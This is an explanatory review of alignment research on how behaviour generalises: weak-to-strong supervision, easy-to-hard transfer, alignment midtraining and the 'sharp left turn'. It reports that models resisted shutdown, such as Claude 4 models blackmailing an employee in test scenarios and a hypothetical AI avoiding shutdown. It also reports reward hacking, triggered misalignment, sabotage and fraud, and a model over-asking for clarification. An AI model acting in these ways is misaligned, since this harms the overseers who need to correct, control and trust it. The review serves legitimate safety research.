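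A likely explanation is that the five models learned similar associations from similar text. If pretraining teaches a model that people who give reckless medical advice also give reckless DIY advice, that association could spread the behaviour from one domain to the other in any architecture that can learn the association. The persona directions that Wang and colleagues found fit this explanation, although they studied only OpenAI's transformers.

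The evidence is limited, however. The study includes only one state-space model, and the larger Qwen model supplied many of the runs, so a line could fit the pooled results well even if a smaller group of runs departed from it. The wide range of learning rates also raises R², because some models learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe advice nearly every time. The choice of layers, which changed the slope substantially, is a training choice within a fixed architecture.

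### What the line cannot predict

All the tests involved single questions and answers, and even the largest model was far smaller than current frontier systems. An agent that works for hours with tools could behave differently. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judging criteria. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were unsafe under the study's main instructions for judging advice, while 4.3% were misaligned under the stricter criteria from Betley and colleagues. The relationships between domains were similar under both, but much of what the study measures is careless advice rather than malice.

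An error of 10 percentage points also matters more for some behaviours than for others. Developers can tolerate it when predicting whether a model will give bad advice 30% or 40% of the time. For sabotage, they need to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, and the tests had at most 396 questions per domain, which is too few to do so.

Real training data usually mix good and bad examples, and this can make behaviour in one domain a poor guide to behaviour in another. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the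 rate with that prompt was still 22.3%.

Misalignment can be triggered by a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on good examples can also hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed misalignment in their tests, but Dubiński and colleagues still found some after 10,000 when the prompt resembled the original training data.

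Predictions might improve if they used more than a single rate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

The most serious limitation is that fitting each line requires measured rates in both of the domains it connects. A developer who has measured several older models on both medical and DIY questions can estimate how a new model will behave on DIY questions from its medical advice alone. But there are no such measurements for a situation that no model has yet faced, such as a real opportunity to take control of the computers it runs on. Simulations can supply some data, but using it assumes that models behave the same way when the opportunity is real.

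## Supervising on easy or checkable cases and relying on transfer to harder ones

Developers can fit a line relating behaviour in two domains only if they can measure it in both. They can't do this for some of the tasks that matter most for alignment, because people can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Several alignment methods therefore train a model on cases that people can judge and rely on the results carrying over to cases they can't.

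### Where the methods depend on transfer

The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. During this training, the reward model has to score answers that nobody rated, and these may become less like the rated ones as the assistant changes.

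In weak supervision, the labels come from a person or model that is often wrong, and developers hope that a more capable model will learn the intended task anyway. In another method, developers train one model to explain the internal activity of a second. They can train the explainer only on questions they can check independently, such as whether the second model's text mentions a city. But they want to use it for questions they can't check, such as whether the second model is planning to deceive them.

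*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as training on a proxy for the true task. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that does well on the proxy may have learned what makes models honest, or only how they behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, the training will also be poor. Developers cannot measure the transfer directly, because they have no reliable way to score the true task.

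In 2026 the alignment researcher Leo Gao observed that many alignment proposals contain a step where good behaviour generalises out of distribution as if by "magic". Gao's principle is that a proposal should avoid such a step, make a strong case that it needs less magic than its rivals, or test the step and understand it deeply.

One respondent agreed that generalisation should be measured, but warned against dismissing proposals in advance because they contain an out-of-distribution step. By that standard, the respondent argued, neural networks should hardly work at all. Simply training on enough examples worked for next-token prediction, so it might work for good conduct too.

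This is a good objection to rejecting every such step, but Gao's principle also allows developers to test the step. Testing was easy for next-token prediction because any new text contains the right answers. For a task that people cannot judge, developers need some substitute for those answers.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced an experiment that provides a substitute. The team, which included Gao, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of a future superhuman model. They chose tasks with known answers, so they could measure how far the larger model surpassed its supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

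1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

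A student can surpass its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its mistakes are random, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every question, so a student trained on its labels could learn to answer them all correctly. But if the mistakes all fall on one recognisable type of question, such as those about sarcastic reviews, a student that predicts the labels perfectly will repeat every mistake.

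Burns and colleagues trained stronger "student" models on labels from weaker "supervisors", using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels was recovered. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to alignment practice, which was training a reward model to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred. The study did not establish why they did so much worse on this task.

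Some changes to training helped, including an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tested several possible improvements and found possible signs of consistent benefit only from a version of this term.

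Burns and colleagues also trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This helped with chess but not with reward models. *Trust Functions* (2026) improves on this approach by using the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct and then becomes the next supervisor.

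Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiment may overstate how well this approach would work with superhuman models. First, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for them to predict. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so they could learn to give the answers that people would approve of. Second, the students had seen human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may not appear in any text and could be harder to draw out.

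### Searching for better methods automatically

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to use a model with 0.5 billion weights to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

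The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while a second method worked on mathematics but not coding. When the researchers tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see how each scored against the correct answers. Some used these scores to pick the best of many random seeds. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such scores. The experiment is good evidence that methods exist for recovering nearly the whole gap on a particular dataset, but much weaker evidence that anyone could find them without such scores.

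### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's extra accuracy, which cannot come from the labels, comes from pretraining. They analyse a simplified task in which the correct answer depends on one direction in a space of *d* dimensions, which the model has to find. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√*d* with the right one. With 10,000 dimensions, that is about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. They adapt a proof by Jones-McCormick and colleagues that, on a class of hard tasks, a model starting from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples is only proportional to *d*.

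Pretraining can start the model much closer to the right direction. Yao and colleagues prove that within a region around that direction, gradient descent on the supervisor's labels tends to move the model towards the correct answer while it is farther than *φ*/*μ* from that answer. *μ* is the strength of the pull towards the correct answer, and *φ* bounds how much the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The model therefore improves at first, possibly beyond its supervisor, and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's errors. The region guaranteed by their proof is narrow, reaching between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the right direction in the three examples they calculated, but in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees.

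Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of the open Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions did not surpass their supervisors, but the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. This suggests that weak labels mostly direct a model to something it has already learned. If so, the method should work best for concepts the model learned well in pretraining, and success on ordinary language questions is weaker evidence that it will work for concepts that are rare or absent in the training text.

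Preparing a model before reinforcement learning can also help it generalise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason using very little data, noisy rewards or rewards that did not rely on correct answers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights did not generalise in any of the three settings. It generalised in all three when it was first pretrained further on relevant text and fine-tuned on written reasoning. The fine-tuning was necessary, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect.

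Rahman and colleagues also found that it was a warning sign if the training reward quickly reached its maximum, because models that showed this pattern had mostly memorised their examples. In models that generalised, the training reward and performance on other problems rose together for a long time.

### When the supervisor is out of distribution

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled examples from the same distribution as its own training data. Human supervisors will not always have this advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

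When a small image classifier supervised a larger one on ordinary photographs, the larger student recovered about 61% of the gap. The supervisor then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption it had not seen in training. For 11 of them, the student did worse than its supervisor.

Natural shifts also caused problems. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods, the supervisors averaged 45.6% accuracy and the students trained on their labels averaged 46.8%. The same large model averaged 81.2% when trained on correct labels, so it could learn the tasks, but training on the supervisors' labels closed almost none of the gap.

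Text gave better results. When the supervisor labelled product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, the students recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap. In a test closer to alignment, a supervisor trained to judge which answers were more helpful had to judge which were less harmful. Its student recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% for the student of a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the comparison favours the first student, which had three times as many training examples.

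Reporting a student's improvement as a percentage of the gap between supervisor and ceiling can also make a tiny gain look substantial. On one set of medical exam questions, the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. The student's gain of 0.3 points counted as an average recovery of 18%.

Jeon and colleagues improved the results by using several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. With three supervisors, average recovery on the three natural image shifts rose from 1.8% to 16.1%. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it had no access to the correct answers. But the approach depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If human experts share a misconception, their agreement will make the wrong label look more reliable.

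### Weak critics instead of weak labels

A weak supervisor may be able to point out a flaw in an answer without knowing the correct answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large model answers a question, a smaller one criticises the answer and the large model revises it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised the large model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test, criticism from another small model raised accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1%.

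Some of this gain may come from the chance to revise. The researchers did not test a large model that revised its answers without criticism, but they did test bad criticism. Where possible, they chose a critique that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, then reused it for every attempt at that question. The scores below are the percentage of questions that the large model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

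| Large model's attempts | Following instructions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No criticism or revision | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| Revision after ordinary criticism | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Revision after bad criticism | 88.0 | 83.3 |

On the instruction test, most of the improvement remained even when the criticism was bad, which suggests that it came from the revising itself. On the science questions, bad criticism eliminated the improvement, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered there.

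Jin and colleagues also trained large models to answer as they would have after criticism, so that the models would no longer need a critic. Average accuracy on the instruction test peaked at 68.7%, up from 61.6%. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The training used only critiques that led to a revised answer known to be correct. Although the critic did not need the correct answers, the researchers needed them to select these critiques, so the method does not yet extend to tasks that nobody can check.

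### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can also train a model on easy cases, where labels are reliable, and hope that it generalises to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging results from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on easy problems could generalise to harder ones, even though models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily solve them. Such a reward model could help train another model on problems too hard for people to label.

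Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Difficulty has no obvious scale, unlike length, so they estimated it from the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that scores each model's ability and each question's difficulty so that the difference between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. They sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

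Transfer was strongest between groups of similar difficulty and declined as the gap widened. When the gap was large, the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but much less with the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones, and on one set of reasoning tasks it made models worse at the easy questions.

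Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert ratings, had little relation to difficulty for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and model difficulty in one mathematics dataset. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another.

This mismatch could explain part of the conflict with the earlier studies. If people decide which questions are hard, the hard group will include many that models find easy, so success on it may not require much transfer. But Hase and colleagues also used some model-based measures of difficulty, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier studies also divided questions into only two or three levels, which leaves smaller gaps between training and test questions than ten levels do. Hase and colleagues noted that the benefit of easy data may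 decline when the gap is large enough.

The studies also made different comparisons, so their conclusions can differ and both be correct. Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly before fine-tuning, 42% after training on hard questions and 41% after training on easy ones. Hase and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, and would conclude that easy data is almost as good as hard data. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, and would conclude that easy data barely helps. Small gains are especially likely in Kordi and colleagues' study because its models had already been trained to follow instructions and some of its training groups were tiny. One dataset had only 756 questions, or about 76 per group.

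Kordi and colleagues did not test reward models, so their results do not contradict Sun and colleagues' findings about them. A reward model might transfer further than a model that has to write the answer, because judging a solution can be easier than producing one.

For alignment, the important boundary is between cases that people can judge and cases they cannot, which may not match what is easy or hard for a model. Transfer to a case that is hard for people may be easier than it looks, because the case may be easy for the model. The cases people can judge may also leave out some that are hard for the model.

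Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer by having non-experts supervise training on tasks that only experts can judge, then having experts score the results. Another option is to test models on research problems that people solved after the training data ends, since the answers are known but the model hasn't seen them. Either test would measure the step that Gao wants developers to justify, at least for tasks within reach of human experts.

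## Training values for situations that cannot be demonstrated

Some situations are hard to include in training. Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to escape their control, and they can't write examples for cases nobody has thought of. Several developers therefore supplement examples with the reasons for good behaviour and a description of the character they want the model to have. They hope a model that has learned why deception is wrong will also be honest in situations the examples don't cover.

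### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic turned to this approach after a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, a model working as an agent with access to company email sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had used ordinary chat without the tools an agent works with. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining text, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

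Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, although the assistant behaved well in both sets.

In another set of examples, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, while test-like scenarios took 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better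 than with no extra training.

Training on scenarios close to a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios close to the tests. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

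### What alignment midtraining adds

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it with conversations and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Alignment midtraining comes between these two stages. The model still predicts the next token, but its training text now includes documents about how an AI should behave. Other language models usually write these documents, which may be news articles, memos, research papers or short stories.

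The documents are meant to change the model's inductive bias for the next stage of training, so that they influence which lesson it draws from examples that fit several lessons equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect with two copies of a small Llama model. One trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same conversations, which included statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second agreed with more pro-American political positions.

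### Evidence that it works

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Each model answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model answering the question. For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The remaining questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

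| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better evidence of generalisation, though its questions have the same two-choice format as the others and cover related risks. All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen extra documents on aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. It lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two percentage points.

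After post-training, the model that had seen extra documents on misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which does not fit the simple idea that models imitate the AIs they read about. The models were also too weak to test as agents, and the extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

To test agents, Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why a model should not protect itself at any cost, and used it to train two models with 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning conversations were short and simple, while the tests involved long tasks in which the model discovered that it might be replaced. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%. For one of the models, the advantage of adding midtraining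 disappeared when the fine-tuning set was large enough, because both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero.

Models trained on a specification that only listed rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20% of the time with that kind of specification, 12% with one that added more detailed rules, and 2% with one that explained the reasons for the original rules.

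Anthropic uses a similar method in production. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, which may include some human-like qualities. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably. Some stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

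Researchers at Google DeepMind tried both stages on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved behaviour on all four of their safety tests, and midtraining improved it on most of them. But midtraining took weeks to get right and often damaged the model's other abilities. An early set of example conversations, which showed the model responding to vague requests with clarifying questions, also taught it to ask for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?".

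### Ordering safety examples by difficulty

Developers can also improve behaviour on poorly covered cases by reordering the training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the safe one over the unsafe one. DPO measures how far the model's preferences have moved from those of a fixed reference model.

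They estimated the difficulty of each pair by having the untrained model answer the question and measuring how similar its answer was to the safe and unsafe answers. A similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one gives a margin of 0.3, which makes the pair easy, while similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 give a margin of −0.3, which makes it hard. Training ran in three stages from easy to hard, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference for the next.

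They tested this on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, using versions without their original safety training. On harms that were rare in the training data, such as malware, the share of harmful answers fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5% with this method. On common harms it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so the method seems to improve safety generally, not just on rare harms.

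Sorting the examples explains only part of the gain. Across three unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was 23.5% after ordinary DPO, about 19% when the pairs were presented in a fixed order from easy to hard without separate stages, and 9.9% with the full method. All these tests involve requests for harmful help, so they don't show how an agent would act when its own goals are at stake.

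### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

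The three copies ranked as expected on the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on most chat tests, which covered topics such as deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs was less likely to blackmail someone, but it did worse on a test of concern for human well-being.

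Both of these copies did at least as well on the chat tests as the one that had skipped midtraining. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the documents behaved. The three copies had similar average scores on tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

OpenAI presents these as early results for one kind of document, fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions. Explanations of a model's principles, more text, or an earlier start might work better. Still, the expected ranking on questions that resemble the documents did not carry over to the chat and agent tests overall, which is a reason not to judge midtraining by such questions.

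### The ship-dispatch test

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the researchers could control exactly what the examples revealed. The model assigns trading voyages to crews in a fictional world. A charter, which never mentions cost, requires it to choose among qualified crews mainly by who has had the fewest voyages that year. A model that wanted to maximise profit would instead choose the cheapest qualified crew. Suppose one qualified crew has had three voyages and asks 600 coins, and another has had seven and asks 400. The charter favours the first crew and profit the second. If the first crew asked only 300 coins, both motives would lead to the same choice, and the example would be ambiguous.

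In the main experiment, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, was trained on 190 million tokens that included documents about AIs following the charter. A control model was trained on unrelated text. Both then learned the task from 8,192 examples. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when it conflicted with profit.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text |
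|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% |
| 2% favour the charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% |

The first row confirms that midtraining can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples. But changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit almost eliminated the effect, and midtraining on a billion tokens raised the 13% only to 17%. In the control model, 164 examples favouring the charter had most of the effect of midtraining.

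This is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence about which motive is right, so all the evidence comes from the 164 others, which favor profit. Suppose midtraining makes the charter a million times more probable than profit as an explanation, and each conflicting example is ten times more probable if profit is the aim. For an ideal Bayesian learner, six such examples make the two explanations equally probable. The CoinRun agents were similarly sensitive to moving the coin in 2% of their training levels. A small share of informative examples can therefore help or harm, depending on whether they support the right motive or goal.

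Developers may want later training to be able to correct earlier training, so this sensitivity isn't always a fault. But real post-training includes mistakes, such as rewards for cheating, and midtraining might offer little protection against them.

Midtraining may offer more when the other examples clearly support the intended values. Baines and colleagues repeated part of the study by Li and colleagues and found that, when 2% of the fine-tuning examples opposed the specification, the misbehaviour rate was 31% with midtraining and 65% without it. The rate was 6% with no opposing examples, so the protection was only partial. They also tried to reproduce the cheese experiment on six models, but midtraining and fine-tuning together had a clear effect beyond their separate contributions in only about half of the comparisons.

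The researchers also tested rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the midtraining documents but never decided the choice in a fine-tuning example. Even when all the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules only 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. A model with 27 billion weights followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without.

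Many of the midtraining documents included worked examples of the two rules. When the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. In a similar test with ambiguous fine-tuning, a model with 12 billion weights followed the charter 22% of the time without charter documents, 65% with the usual documents and 37% with documents that contained no worked examples. Developers can write a story about a situation they could never stage, so documents can cover more situations than demonstrations can. But developers can't write examples for a situation nobody has imagined, so the model would have to rely on the general description.

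### Stated values and actions

After fine-tuning on the 164 profit-seeking examples, the model still knew the charter, listed its criteria when asked how it would choose a crew, and said it preferred following rules to making money. In these conversations it was nearly indistinguishable from the model that followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues trained another model using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheaper crew anyway.

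A likely reason is that the two tests draw on different parts of the training data. A question about the charter resembles the midtraining documents, while a list of crews and prices resembles the fine-tuning examples. The profit-seeking examples contained no discussion of values, so they could change the model's choices without changing its answers to questions about values.

Jose and Stastny found a more troubling version of this gap. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws in their training tasks. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. They hoped it could then learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways, since models can do this when the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable. Instead, after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the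 documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

Models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views adopted those views when they later learned to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but may have unpredictable effects when used to override an old one. The models' stated beliefs looked right in both cases, so one could not predict the outcome from them.

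A model's stated values are still some evidence of how it will behave. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, those that answered questions about the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. However, Google DeepMind's early models could recall the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly observe models' choices in detailed scenarios instead of asking them about their preferences.

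Good choices in ordinary tests can also hide misaligned behaviour that appears under other prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used midtraining to limit the spread of risky advice learned in later fine-tuning. The models gave less risky advice under a plain prompt, but misalignment rose sharply when the prompt contained an invented word from their training, because the training had tied the behaviour to that word without removing it.

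In a more demanding test, Baines and colleagues made good behaviour more expensive by raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. The model trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew, while the one trained on some profit-seeking examples abandoned it as the price rose, a difference that had not appeared in conversation.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most in their later training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the lessons of the documents. OpenAI's later training taught reasoning and coding and did not reinforce those lessons. Unrelated training may even erase what the documents taught. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on documents, and it scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% after training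 on example conversations. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

One way around this is to add the values after the rest of training. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons on documents that reflect a set of principles. They could train an add-on using a base model, then attach it to the finished assistant. The add-ons made models more resistant to prompts designed to defeat safety training, even though the add-ons' training data contained no harmful requests.

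The documents also differed. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios, while Anthropic combined stories with explanations of its constitution and put much effort into quality. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better methods than are publicly available. Model size does not explain the disagreement in any simple way. The model with 4 billion weights that Baines and colleagues tested did not respond to midtraining, while their larger models did, yet OpenAI's much more capable model showed little lasting effect.

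Anthropic's results support the claim that documents and explained examples improve behaviour in some unfamiliar situations when the rest of training encourages the same behaviour. The tests by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues show that documents can't be relied on to make up for later training that doesn't address the intended behaviour or teaches the wrong one. Kutasov and colleagues would probably agree, since they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests of agentic misbehaviour, but they stress that it could still cause harm in situations the tests don't cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new scenarios.

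We can learn little about the effect of architecture from these studies, because they vary the documents, examples and rewards but nearly always train transformers. Baines and colleagues got different results from different model families when they repeated the cheese experiment, but those families also differ in their pretraining text and other aspects of training. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to pretrain a transformer and a state-space model on the same text, give both the same charter documents and ambiguous examples, and compare how many conflicting examples it takes to change each model's choices.

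## Whether capabilities or alignment generalise further

Explaining values to a model can improve its behaviour in some unfamiliar situations, but its abilities may carry over to many more. Since at least 2022, alignment researchers have debated whether capabilities or alignment generalise further. If capabilities do, a system could remain competent in situations where it no longer behaves well, which is more dangerous than if it also lost its competence.

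### What "further" can mean

"Generalising further" can mean working in more situations, surviving more training, or recovering better from errors. An assistant trained to write good code and to be honest might still code well in long tasks where it stops being honest. Months of extra training on programming might improve its code but make it less honest. Or it might have small faults in both, and fix its coding faults by running its programs, while nothing prompts it to fix its dishonesty.

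"Alignment" is ambiguous too, because it can mean knowing what people want or being motivated to provide it. A successful con artist understands the victim's wishes but isn't motivated to fulfil them. Some arguments that alignment generalises further are mainly about this knowledge, while the opposing arguments are mainly about motivation, so both could be correct.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training distribution, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. He doesn't think it requires a system that redesigns itself, because humans far outperform chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains, and he expects that kind of general intelligence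 to be enough.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then its abilities improve sharply. The training that corrected its reasoning errors still works, but the training to accept shutdown does not. Shutdown would prevent the AI from achieving almost any goal, so a good enough planner has a reason to avoid it.

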